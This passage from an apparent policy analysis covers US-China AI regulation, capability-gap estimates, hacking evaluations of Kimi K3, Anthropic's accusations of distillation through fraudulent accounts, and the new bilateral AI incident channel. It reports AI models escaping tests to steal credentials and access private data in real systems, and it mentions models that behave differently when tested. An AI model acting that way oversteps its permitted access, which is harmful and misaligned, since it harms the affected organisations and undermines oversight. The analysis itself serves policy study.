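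A national standard that took effect in November 2025 describes the assessment and lists 31 risks, including content that threatens state power, discrimination and breaches of privacy. Testers ask the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The company can run the tests itself or hire someone else to do it. The standard mainly concerns the content of answers, so a model that is very good at breaking into computers could still pass.

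Since September 2025, China has also required providers to label AI-generated content, both visibly and in the file's metadata. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to monitor AI risks better and raises the maximum fine for the most serious security failures to 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million. The personal information law allows much larger fines, up to 5% of a company's annual turnover.

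Of the two countries, China also comes closer to requiring the audit that the post describes. Since May 2025, companies that handle the personal information of more than 10 million people have had to audit their compliance at least every two years. They can do this themselves, but the regulator can order an outside audit after a serious leak or when it finds major risks. A Chinese company whose coding tool secretly sorted users by region could plausibly face such an order.

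The post leaves out a partial US equivalent, the Federal Trade Commission's power to investigate companies for deceiving consumers. The commission's privacy settlements often require many years of outside assessments. The US government could have addressed part of the second condition by using this power to investigate Claude Code's hidden marker, without waiting for Congress.

Chinese privacy rules protect users from companies much more than from the state. ChinaTalk describes domestic surveillance in China as a de facto assumption and says companies must hand over user data when the government asks. It also found many Chinese observers arguing that the question behind the Pentagon dispute was settled in China years ago, because commercial AI companies there never claimed a right to limit military use.

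Chinese rules on frontier risks, such as a model escaping human control or helping to make a biological weapon, are mostly voluntary. A government-backed AI Safety Governance Framework, revised in September 2025, discusses loss of control but creates no penalties. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed safety commitments that included testing their models for dangerous behaviour. Thorbecke, drawing on the research group Concordia AI, writes that regulators are shifting their concern from AI systems' output to their capabilities.

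In a July speech in Shanghai, Xi urged countries to establish laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems for AI, according to Xiao. He was calling for future measures, and China's compulsory assessment at the time still dealt mostly with content.

The table compares the main rules. The middle column covers the laws of California and New York.

| | US federal government | California and New York | China |
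|---|---|---|---|
| Safety testing | Voluntary; up to 30 days' access for the government, for cyber abilities | Large developers must publish and follow their own methods for assessing catastrophic risk | Compulsory assessment before public launch, mainly of content |
| Disclosure | Vetting framework unpublished | Public framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Filing with the regulator; labels on AI-generated content |
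| Incident reporting | No general duty for AI developers | California: 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk. New York: 72 hours, from 2027 | One to four hours for serious network incidents; no general duty for dangerous behaviour in tests |
| Audit | None required for frontier models | None required | Personal data audits for the largest companies; none required for frontier risks |
| Main penalty | Loss of government contracts | Fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York | Suspension of service and fines under the cybersecurity and data laws |

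Chinese companies face more compulsory checks before a public launch, while large developers in California must tell the public more about catastrophic risks. Even if Beijing proposed its own rules for AI models as the common standard, the two governments would still have no agreed way to test for the dangers they planned to discuss.

### What companies publish and whom they let in

Five of ten leading Chinese developers passed Concordia AI's count, which sets a low bar. A developer that released ten models in the year would pass if it published safety results for one. The count also covers only published results, so a Chinese company that did not pass may still have completed the compulsory assessment and given the results only to the regulator.

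For a December 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns for stricter controls on AI, had experts grade eight American and Chinese companies on their safety practices. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Meta and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai each received a D, and Alibaba, also Chinese, received a D-.

The institute's grades cover much more than published test results, so they can't be compared directly with Concordia's count, and they reflect the institute's own views of good practice. They still suggest that the three leading American developers were ahead of their Chinese rivals, but that American companies did not always have better records. SB 53, which now requires large developers to publish some of what they used to publish voluntarily, took effect shortly after the survey came out.

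After the post appeared, two American companies went further and let outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic's October 2026 arrangement with METR covers six METR staff. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says that each organisation works within an agreed scope and that OpenAI can remove confidential information or ask for a delay.

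These arrangements give outsiders a closer view than any law in the table requires, but they satisfy only part of the post's demand. The companies chose the evaluators and agreed the terms with them, and the evaluators examine model safety, not how products identify their users. The second condition was also addressed to Washington, which had no part in these agreements and could not force the companies to renew them.

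### Would the three breaches have had to be reported?

The three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July are a useful test of the rules because they were serious but not catastrophic. The models stole credentials and accessed private data, but nobody was physically hurt.

California's SB 53 would probably not have required Anthropic to report what its models did. The law applies only to models whose training passed a computing threshold. For those models, a "critical safety incident" must usually involve death, bodily injury or a catastrophe on the scale the law defines. The only other incidents that count are those in which a model deceives its developer to get around its controls, in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk, and Anthropic found no sign that its models had tried to hide what they did.

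If the law had applied, Anthropic would have met the 15-day deadline for the first three breaches, which it found by 24 July and published on 30 July. It might have missed the deadline for the fourth, which staff found in August and the company disclosed on 9 September. A report to California would have been confidential, so the public might have learned less from it than from Anthropic's own account.

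Federal law would not have filled the gap. In his June order, Trump told prosecutors to prioritise cases in which people use AI to break into computers, but the order creates no duty to report an accident. The main computer crime law generally requires intent. State data breach laws can require notice to the people affected, but that duty falls mainly on the organisation that holds the data. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed anything.

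If a Chinese developer's unreleased model had instead attacked three Chinese companies in the same way, China's rules on generative AI would not have applied, because they do not cover tests of models that have not been offered to the public. China's rules on network incidents, in force since November 2025, require reports within one hour for critical infrastructure and four hours for most other networks. But the operator of the affected network has the duty to report, and only when an incident reaches a threshold such as a leak of more than a million people's data or direct losses above 5 million yuan. The most serious of the Claude breaches reached a database with several hundred rows, so a similar breach would probably not have met the data threshold.

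The law on personal information has no such minimum. As in the United States, a company in China would have to report the theft of its users' data only after discovering it. It would then have to tell the authorities, and usually the users as well.

Under either system, a developer that found such breaches in its own logs could probably have kept them from the government. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to report a model acting on its own, outside a user's request, if this showed an increased risk of critical harm. That wording might have covered the Claude breaches, but the amended act follows California's narrower definition.

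## Where a security threat ends and competition begins

Yuyuan Tantian's first condition was that the participants jointly separate real security threats from ordinary technological competition. This is hard because one capability can be both. A model that finds faults in software helps a company repair its code and helps an attacker break in, and the country with the best such model gains customers as well as an advantage in hacking. The two sides also use different data: Yuyuan Tantian's post cites a ranking in which Chinese models have nearly caught up with American ones, while US government testers find a wide gap in hacking.

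### What the 2.7% gap measures

The post's figure comes from the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford University's HAI institute. The figure is based on ratings from Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. In March 2026, the top American model, Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points and the top Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The 39-point difference is 2.7% of the Chinese model's score.

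A percentage is a poor way to express this gap because the zero point of such ratings is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every score, the gap would shrink to 1.6% although no model had changed. The gap in points is more informative. By the standard chess formula, a player with a 39-point lead should win about 56% of the time, so voters only slightly preferred the American model.

That supports the post's claim of near parity in everyday use. But voters judge the answers they see, which rarely show whether a model could break into a company's network. Stanford HAI also cites research suggesting that developers can raise their Arena ranking by adapting to the site, for example by testing versions of a model privately. The figure also predates Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April.

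Other estimates of the gap use different scales. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports that analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 15% early in 2026, 9% in May and about 3% after DeepSeek released its V4.1 Flash model in September. The article also quotes Stanford's figure of 2.7% for March. The two sources cannot be measuring the same thing, since Stanford's figure shows near parity in the spring and Bloomberg's figures show a large American lead.

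### How many months behind

Many evaluators instead measure the gap by how long ago an American model reached the level of the best Chinese one. CAISI (2026), the testing centre in the US Commerce Department, estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind in April. Its method, taken from educational testing, treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. It estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, and assumes that the chance of success depends only on the difference between them.

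In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models that were two months old. The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. On a set of graduate science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. The gap was wider on a software test that CAISI keeps secret (44% to 78%) and on a set of hacking challenges (32% to 71%).

CAISI is a US government body, so a Chinese negotiator would have reason to doubt its numbers. However, it chose its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check its set-up. It keeps some tests secret so that developers can't train on the questions, but this also prevents outsiders from repeating the measurement.

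Moonshot AI's announcement of Kimi K3 on 16 July reopened the argument. In the results Moonshot published for 35 tests, the model beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, an essay by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), points out that none of the 35 tests covered hacking, biology or chemistry. The analyst calculated the gap between Chinese and American models with two indexes. One, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, gives more than half its weight to agent work and short coding problems. The other, the Epoch Capabilities Index, adjusts for the difficulty of each test. Epoch AI, the research group that publishes it, has found an American model in the lead at every point since 2023.

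| Estimate | Chinese model | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, nine tests in five fields | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| scaling01, with the Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3 | About 1.5 months |
| scaling01, with the Epoch index | Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Epoch AI, average since 2023 | Best model at each date | 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14 |

Some American analysts consider even the lower Epoch figure too large. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, quoted in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, wrote that Kimi K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a six-to-eight-month lag. By late November, however, Ahmed (2026) was warning in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might trail by up to nine months as export controls and a crackdown on distillation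 took effect.

The Chinese experts China Daily interviewed were more cautious than the post. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University put the gap at two to three months. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a government research academy, called Chinese models broadly comparable in basic abilities but weaker in demanding reasoning and tool use. Those two abilities matter most for separating security threats from competition, because attacking a network is a long task that requires both.

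### Hacking, and why Beijing fears Mythos

The best public comparison of hacking ability is *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI. In one part, each model tried to turn 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32%, well below the leading American models. On average, the leading American models achieved the most serious result, an attack that lets the intruder run any command, for 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it for none.

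In the other part, the models attacked a simulated company network. The full attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. But Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, so UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone gives it a way in. The simulated network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a route through it, so a real company would be harder to attack.

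The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Kimi K3's safeguards were on but did not stop it. A criminal might therefore get more help from Kimi K3 than from a stronger American model that refuses to answer. Moonshot also planned to let anyone download the model, and a developer cannot take back downloaded copies. According to the post, Washington calls Chinese models threats because they are cheaper and more open. These results show that openness can itself be a security problem, including for China.

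Most of the evidence about Mythos comes from Anthropic and its partners, including the April announcement and the report on the break-ins. Jeffrey Ding read an account of Mozilla's work with Mythos as a wake-up call, but also as a sign that many of Mozilla's systems were already fairly well protected. He doubts that AI will help attackers more than defenders.

Chinese officials cannot settle the question by testing the model. They asked for access and did not get it, according to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* (2026), a collection of expert comments. One contributor reports that Chinese security contractors openly admit that nobody can ever repair every flaw and that China has no comparable tool to respond with. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, has said that the winner will be whoever first uses AI agents to build new systems for both attack and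 defence.

Beijing's fear is reasonable on this evidence. A model that helps defenders find flaws in Chinese networks would also help an American agency find them, and Anthropic and Washington choose who may use it. Beijing's demand for access is harder to separate from competition, because the contractors who want to close the defensive gap are also trying to build offensive tools.

A joint line between security threats and competition would also have to account for unequal access to models for testing. The American and British governments could test Kimi K3 with little help from Beijing, but Chinese researchers have no lawful way to run the same tests on Mythos. They would have to trust American figures or persuade Anthropic to permit a supervised test.

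### Access to Claude and the distillation accusations

Since September 2025 Anthropic has refused to serve companies that are more than 50% owned by entities in regions it does not support, such as China, even if the companies operate elsewhere. It cites "national security reasons" for keeping Claude out of China and away from Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. It has also cited broader "legal, regulatory, and security risks" (The Hacker News, 2026). In 2026 Amodei also turned down the Chinese think tank that had asked for Mythos.

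The restrictions did not keep Chinese developers out. On 23 February 2026 Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three of them of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude:

- MiniMax, more than 13 million, mainly on coding by AI agents and the use of tools.
- Moonshot AI, more than 3.4 million, on reasoning, coding, data analysis and computer use.
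- DeepSeek, more than 150,000, on reasoning and on grading other models' answers.

DeepSeek is the best known of the three but accounts for only about 1% of the total. In some prompts, it asked Claude for inoffensive ways to answer questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects.

Anthropic says the developers mostly bought access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced any that Anthropic closed. A single prompt could look harmless, so Anthropic says it searched for variations of the same prompt arriving tens of thousands of times across many accounts. It linked the accounts to one another through shared payment methods and synchronised timing, and to particular companies through internet addresses and data attached to the requests. In Moonshot's case, that data matched the public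 profiles of senior staff. Anthropic also says MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

Anthropic's accusation against Alibaba was larger. In a letter to two senators dated 10 June, Anthropic said that operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had set up almost 25,000 fake accounts and used them between 22 April and 5 June for over 28.8 million exchanges with Claude, according to Euronext (2026). That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily produce. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* reports that the operators targeted software engineering and agentic reasoning, the ability to plan and carry out long tasks.

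Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic described the kinds of evidence it had, but in February it published only one approximate example of a prompt and no logs. Someone could compare its claims with MiniMax's release dates, or look for traces of Claude's style in Chinese models, but a resemblance would not show who opened the accounts. The totals are also uncertain, because resellers mix distillation with ordinary customers' requests and Anthropic had to judge which requests were distillation.

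Accusations from OpenAI and the US government partly support Anthropic's. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access limits, according to Just Security. *White House Accuses China of Industrial-Scale Distilling of AI Models* (Alper and Khanna, 2026) reported that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote in April of "industrial-scale campaigns" based mainly in China. The FBI and two other US agencies issued a similar warning in September. However, Anthropic shares technical evidence with other laboratories and the authorities, so these accusations may not be independent.

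The public replies came mainly from the Chinese government and state media. China's embassy in Washington called the April accusations baseless. In September the Commerce Ministry called the American claims groundless, said that many AI companies use distillation, and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly. Alibaba had not responded to the state-run Global Times when the newspaper reported the charge against it in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quoted Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the charge an attempt to "kick away the ladder".

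Tian and the ministry are right that distillation is common, and Anthropic accepts that it can be legitimate, but neither point rebuts the claim about fraudulent accounts. A convincing denial would have to address the payment records and staff profiles, and that would be easier if Anthropic showed them to someone both sides trusted.

### The argument over an American lead

Anthropic argued in its May paper that a close race would itself be a security threat. It said the next two years could decide the competition, and that a government could put a new AI capability into military use within weeks. It also said that if a Chinese laboratory had built Mythos first, the Communist Party would have had early access to a system able to find and penetrate critical American infrastructure. Anthropic added that a close race discourages companies from developing AI responsibly. It therefore wanted Washington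 to tighten controls on chips, restrict Chinese laboratories' access to American models, punish distillation and promote American AI abroad.

The last proposal is hard to justify on security grounds alone. Science and Technology Daily said the paper was closer to a lobbying document than to independent research, and noted that Anthropic charges far more than its Chinese rivals. A commercial interest is a good reason to want evidence that Anthropic does not control, but it does not make the security argument wrong.

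Ding attacked the paper's premises in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. His main objection is that countries take decades to absorb general-purpose technologies. Electricity, for example, changed armies slowly, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. Ding also argues that China is poor at spreading technology through its economy, citing a cloud computing adoption rate about half that of the United States. If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, controls that push China to build its own chips look less attractive.

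Ding's evidence is stronger for whole economies than for hacking. A small team could immediately use a model that finds software flaws, without reorganising an army. Ding partly shares the paper's worry here, because Chinese rules on reporting software flaws might require a laboratory to tell the state what such a model found. But he notes that the rules don't make clear who must report or which flaws count.

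He also questions whether a large American lead would make AI safer. He cites a theoretical study of races between AI teams in which extra competitors increased the danger when capability was low but reduced it when capability was high. He warns that tougher chip controls would undermine the safety cooperation that Anthropic says it wants.

Amodei tried to combine the two aims in an essay on 12 September. ABC News reports that he called for a global slowdown in AI development, partly because he thought swarms of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months. He wrote that a slowdown would need China's cooperation. He also called a Chinese lead a "grave danger" and wanted the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

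Guo Jiakun of China's Foreign Ministry replied on 14 September that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the governance of AI. The Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would look like if Washington also restricted China's computing power. Trump, who had played down calls for a slowdown the day before, said that "whoever wins AI, wins". That remark makes it harder for American negotiators to present the chip controls as purely a safety measure.

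The controls have an effect. Graylin, a technology specialist at the Asia Society, found at the Shanghai AI conference in July that Huawei's AI chips were about two generations behind the international leaders. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chinese developers still trained their best models mostly on advanced Nvidia-class hardware through partners abroad. Supporters of the controls see this as success, while critics say Chinese firms are building permanent ways around the controls. Several of the people Graylin met also argued that a chip shortage leaves developers with less computing power for safety tests.

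Xiao Qian complained that Beijing had no specific objectives for the talks. The same complaint applies to the post's first condition, because the writer asks for a scientific definition of a threat but does not offer one.

### Three restrictions under a joint line

Without an agreed definition, a negotiator could ask whether a restriction targets a dangerous capability that both governments can measure, and whether it would still make sense if the excluded party were not a competitor. The clearest practical proposal Graylin heard in Shanghai, at a session on cooperation over highly advanced AI, was that two sides do not need a common rulebook if they share test suites, a vocabulary for incidents and a standard way to report them. The precedent was the 1972 agreement that helped the American and Soviet navies avoid clashes at sea. Graylin expects hacking and biological or chemical weapons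 in the hands of criminals to be easier subjects than loss of control over AI, which Chinese regulators rarely prioritize.

Withholding Mythos comes closest to passing. The capability is specific, both governments fear it, and Anthropic at first kept the model from the American public as well as from China. According to ChinaFile, even the European Union's cybersecurity agency waited about two months for an invitation. Results from a hacking test that Chinese experts could watch would strengthen the case. Published rules for choosing participants would also help, because without them outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic excluded Chinese hospitals and banks because of a risk or their nationality.

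Anthropic could also meet part of the Chinese objection without handing over the model, by reporting the flaws it finds in software that both countries use. Any agreement would also need an end date, because withholding Mythos will protect very little once anyone can download an equally capable model. scaling01 projects that a Chinese model will match the estimated general ability of the first Mythos between late December 2026 and mid-June 2027, though matching its hacking ability may take longer, given Kimi K3's results.

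Any company may close accounts opened under false names, whatever the users' nationality, so Anthropic needs no security argument to do that. It does need one when it asks the government to punish whole companies, which is why it matters that existing export controls do not cover large-scale distillation (Osmonbekov, 2026). Anthropic argues that copied models are unlikely to keep the originals' safeguards, so dangerous abilities spread without protection.

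The Kimi K3 test supports only half of that argument. The model's safeguards were weak, as Anthropic predicted, but it was furthest behind in the ability that most worries governments. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain this. Plausibly, this is because Claude's public versions refuse many hacking requests, so a model trained on their answers would learn little about hacking. Anthropic says the campaigns targeted coding, reasoning and tool use, which are commercially valuable and only indirectly dangerous. A neutral examiner could settle much of the dispute by reading a sample of the prompts and comparing versions of a model trained with and without the copied answers.

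CAISI (2026) found that another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, had hacking skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which came out about four months earlier. If tests showed that such skills came from distillation, the case for treating it as a security threat would be much stronger. For now it is unclear how much distillation contributed to any Chinese model's abilities.

The ownership ban is the hardest of the three to defend as a security measure. It covers games companies as well as missile designers, and it applies to models that Anthropic considers safe enough to sell to the public in most other countries. Anthropic can argue that Chinese law may compel a parent company to help the intelligence services, and that a subsidiary could pass on its access. But Chinese commentators made a similar argument about American AI after the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Claude, according to the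 Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* (2026). If possible state pressure is enough to exclude a company, either government could exclude almost any company from the other country.

The distillation campaigns also support the ban only in part. They show that some Chinese developers would misuse access, but the accused developers got in anyway, while honest subsidiaries lost the service. Anthropic could make a better case with documented examples of ordinary subsidiaries giving the military or an AI laboratory access to Claude. If there are few, a narrower ban on AI developers, defence suppliers and companies caught reselling access would give most of the same protection. The June order that cut off all foreign nationals was broader still and would be even harder to justify.

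Anthropic may choose its customers for commercial reasons, and a government agreement need not forbid that. The agreement would only stop either side from presenting such a choice as a security measure without evidence. Beijing might also find this inconvenient. Graylin notes July reports that Chinese authorities were considering limits on foreign access to China's most capable models, including some unreleased ones.

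## What the talks after the post produced

Neither condition stopped the talks. American and Chinese officials discussed AI in New York on 20 September, three weeks after the post. Within a week their presidents had agreed to set up the AI Dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, although Washington had offered no public proof that its safety rules bound its own companies. But the objection in the post was only to "substantive" talks, so what the two sides had settled by December also matters.

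### The New York talks

Scott Bessent, who led the American side, sent mixed signals before the meeting. *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) reported his warning that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race. A week later, on 16 September, he sounded milder. *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) quotes him as open to discussing how to avoid "shared risks" and a "bifurcation of our two systems". He expected the talks to cover both open-weight models and closed ones, which a company keeps on its own servers.

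Many leading Chinese models are open, while most leading American ones, including Claude, are closed. An agenda limited to open models would have focused mainly on Chinese companies, so Bessent was accepting that American models were a proper subject too. This was a small move towards reciprocity, though nothing on record links it to the post. According to the same report, the administration had flatly rejected industry calls to slow AI development.

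Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation. The agenda covered AI as well as tariffs, rare earths and other economic matters. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*, the officials discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of potential threats. After the summit, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Bessent concentrated on the incident channel.

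China's Commerce Ministry described the AI talks cautiously. Its spokesperson, He Yadong, called them the two countries' first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). He Yadong needed the qualification because the two governments had already met on AI in Geneva in 2024. The spokesperson called the trade exchanges "candid, in-depth, and constructive" and listed their topics, but gave the AI dialogue only one sentence, without describing its tone or listing its subjects.

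Putting AI into the trade talks had an advantage over the Geneva arrangement, which lapsed after one meeting, because Bessent and He Lifeng already met regularly and could return to AI without organising a separate process. The disadvantage is that trade negotiators are used to exchanging concessions across subjects. If they discuss chip sales and AI safety together, either side may offer a concession on one to gain a concession on the other, which would make it harder to draw the line between security and competition proposed in the post.

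### The September agreement in two versions

Xi met Trump at the White House on 24 September. According to *白宫：中美两国元首同意将相关新兴技术称为“超级智能”，而非“人工智能”* (2026), a Chinese-language report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Xi said the two AI powers should each play to their strengths and not put up defences against each other. He supported further dialogue and joint efforts to prevent misuse, and wanted humans to keep control of the technology. Trump replied that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking. The report does not mention Xi raising Anthropic, audits or any precondition.

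The White House published its account late on 25 September, and China published its own the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, a news report reprinted by ChinaTechNews, quotes the AI passages from both. China's passage also appears in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

| | White House | Chinese government |
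|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Stage reached | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
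| What to call the technology | The leaders agreed on "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" | No such agreement mentioned |

Apart from the name, the passages are nearly identical, which suggests that officials negotiated the wording together. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. Researchers usually use it for systems far more capable than humans, but here it means the ordinary technology. The White House reported that both leaders had agreed to use the term, yet China's text, published afterwards, still used "AI" throughout. The difference probably has no practical effect, but it shows that the two governments could publish different accounts of a simple agreement within a day of making it.

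The dates could matter more, because an October meeting would have satisfied the White House's wording but not China's. Both texts refer to the "next" exchange, so both governments appear to have counted the New York exchange as the first.

The word "benefits" suited Beijing, which since May had wanted a broader agenda than Bessent did. The September wording contains nothing about audits, domestic safety rules, or separating threats from competition.

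AI was seventh of the eight items on the Chinese list, between cooperation on narcotics and the arrival of two giant pandas in Atlanta. The order may not matter, but the trade commitments were much more specific than the one on AI and included tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reported few breakthroughs at the summit and contrasted Xi's concern for human control of AI with Trump's repeated dismissal of fears that AI could threaten humanity.

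Beijing still presented the result as a success. By 28 September it was calling dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

### What the incident channel would have to settle

Some commentators have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz pointed out right after the summit that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would have to tell the other. Both questions were still open on 17 November, when EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements also did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

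The governments could set the threshold for what counts as an incident by harm or by behaviour. A threshold based mostly on harm, like California's, would probably have excluded the Claude breaches, while one based on behaviour, such as a model leaving a test and entering a real system, would have included them.

A low threshold might also have covered a case that EconoTimes describes, in which an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics during an internal exercise in June 2026. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed records tied to individual patients. If the service had belonged to a Chinese ministry, Beijing would certainly have wanted a call. But a low threshold could also lead to frequent minor alerts, which could make officials slow to react to a serious one.

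Bessent has partly answered the question of who would notify whom. He says either government would tell the other about a serious incident involving its own models. If an American company lost control of a model, an American official would therefore have to tell Beijing, perhaps before the public knew. Beijing could use such a warning as evidence for the charges Yuyuan Tantian made against Anthropic, so the two governments would probably need to agree on how a recipient may use what it learns.

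The official also has to know that an incident has happened. During the Cold War, each leader could expect to be told what his own forces were doing. With AI, the developer usually finds out first, if anyone does. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January breach, and neither American nor Chinese rules would clearly have required a developer to report such a case to its government. Unless American developers must report incidents to Washington, Beijing cannot infer much from Washington's silence, because Washington may not know about them. The same is true in the other direction. This is a practical reason for the binding rules demanded in the post, though its writer did not give it.

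Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that Bessent said warnings should be prompt, but no deadline has appeared. Even a prompt warning would not always prevent damage. Real systems had already run Mythos 5's malicious package by the time PyPI removed it, and a call between governments would almost certainly have come too late for them.

It could still have explained that nobody had ordered an attack. Christopher LaRoche warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, according to a summary by EconoTimes, that without shared criteria and a common understanding of how to respond, one country could mistake a technical accident for a hostile act. On that view, the channel would mainly help prevent retaliation, and a call several hours after the event could still be useful.

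At the September summit, the two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry. Neither government's passage on AI mentions a comparable document for the AI channel. A written procedure may exist in private, but the only public information about the channel is the sentence announcing it and Bessent's later remarks.

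American specialists suggested starting small. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) covered an October discussion at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, proposed "selective sharing", in which each side would begin with limited information about incidents, some of it already public, and add more over time. This would avoid a long negotiation over disclosure rules. At first, however, Beijing would learn little about Anthropic beyond what the company already publishes on its website.

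Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, another think tank, thought technical exchanges could improve safety without binding either country. He suggested discussing how to build test environments that a model cannot escape, and how to test models that behave differently when they recognise a test. Both subjects are directly relevant to the Claude breaches. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, rejected arms control as a framework for now because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data. He preferred standards, principles and guidelines.

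None of the three proposed delaying talks until the United States had shown that its rules bind its companies. Chan valued official talks because they showed that China's leaders had approved them. That approval matters for interpreting the post because Xi himself gave it less than a month after a state media account had set terms.

### Shenzhen and the exchange due in November

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest account of what Washington wanted from the next stage. He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in charge of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the countries' differences. China's published summary of the September agreement had not mentioned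 testing before release, so that part may have been an American proposal that Beijing had yet to accept.

The proposal addresses the post's concerns more closely than anything in the September texts. If American officials explained how they test models, Beijing would learn something about supervision in the United States. The White House had not planned to publish its testing framework, so even a confidential briefing would have provided more information than outsiders had received. The officials would also have had to admit that American companies can refuse the tests.

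Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November. It would be their third meeting of the year, and a fourth was expected in Miami in December. Bessent said in the speech that the two countries' leaders had never met so many times in one year, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026).

In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules for AI and Xi urged coordination on safety. Trump had also expressed reluctance to add guardrails in September, because he wanted to preserve the American lead. His position complicates the post's complaint that Washington wants to write everyone's default rules, because a president who opposes global rules is less likely to impose them. But he is also unlikely to agree with China on how to distinguish threats from competition, or to bind American companies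 to satisfy Beijing.

The United States also introduced new chip curbs in the autumn. The governments would have to classify measures like these to draw a joint line, but they had published no agreed test for doing so.

It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. By 17 November neither government had announced a date for it. By early December there was no known public record of a separate meeting, such as a readout, list of participants or press report.

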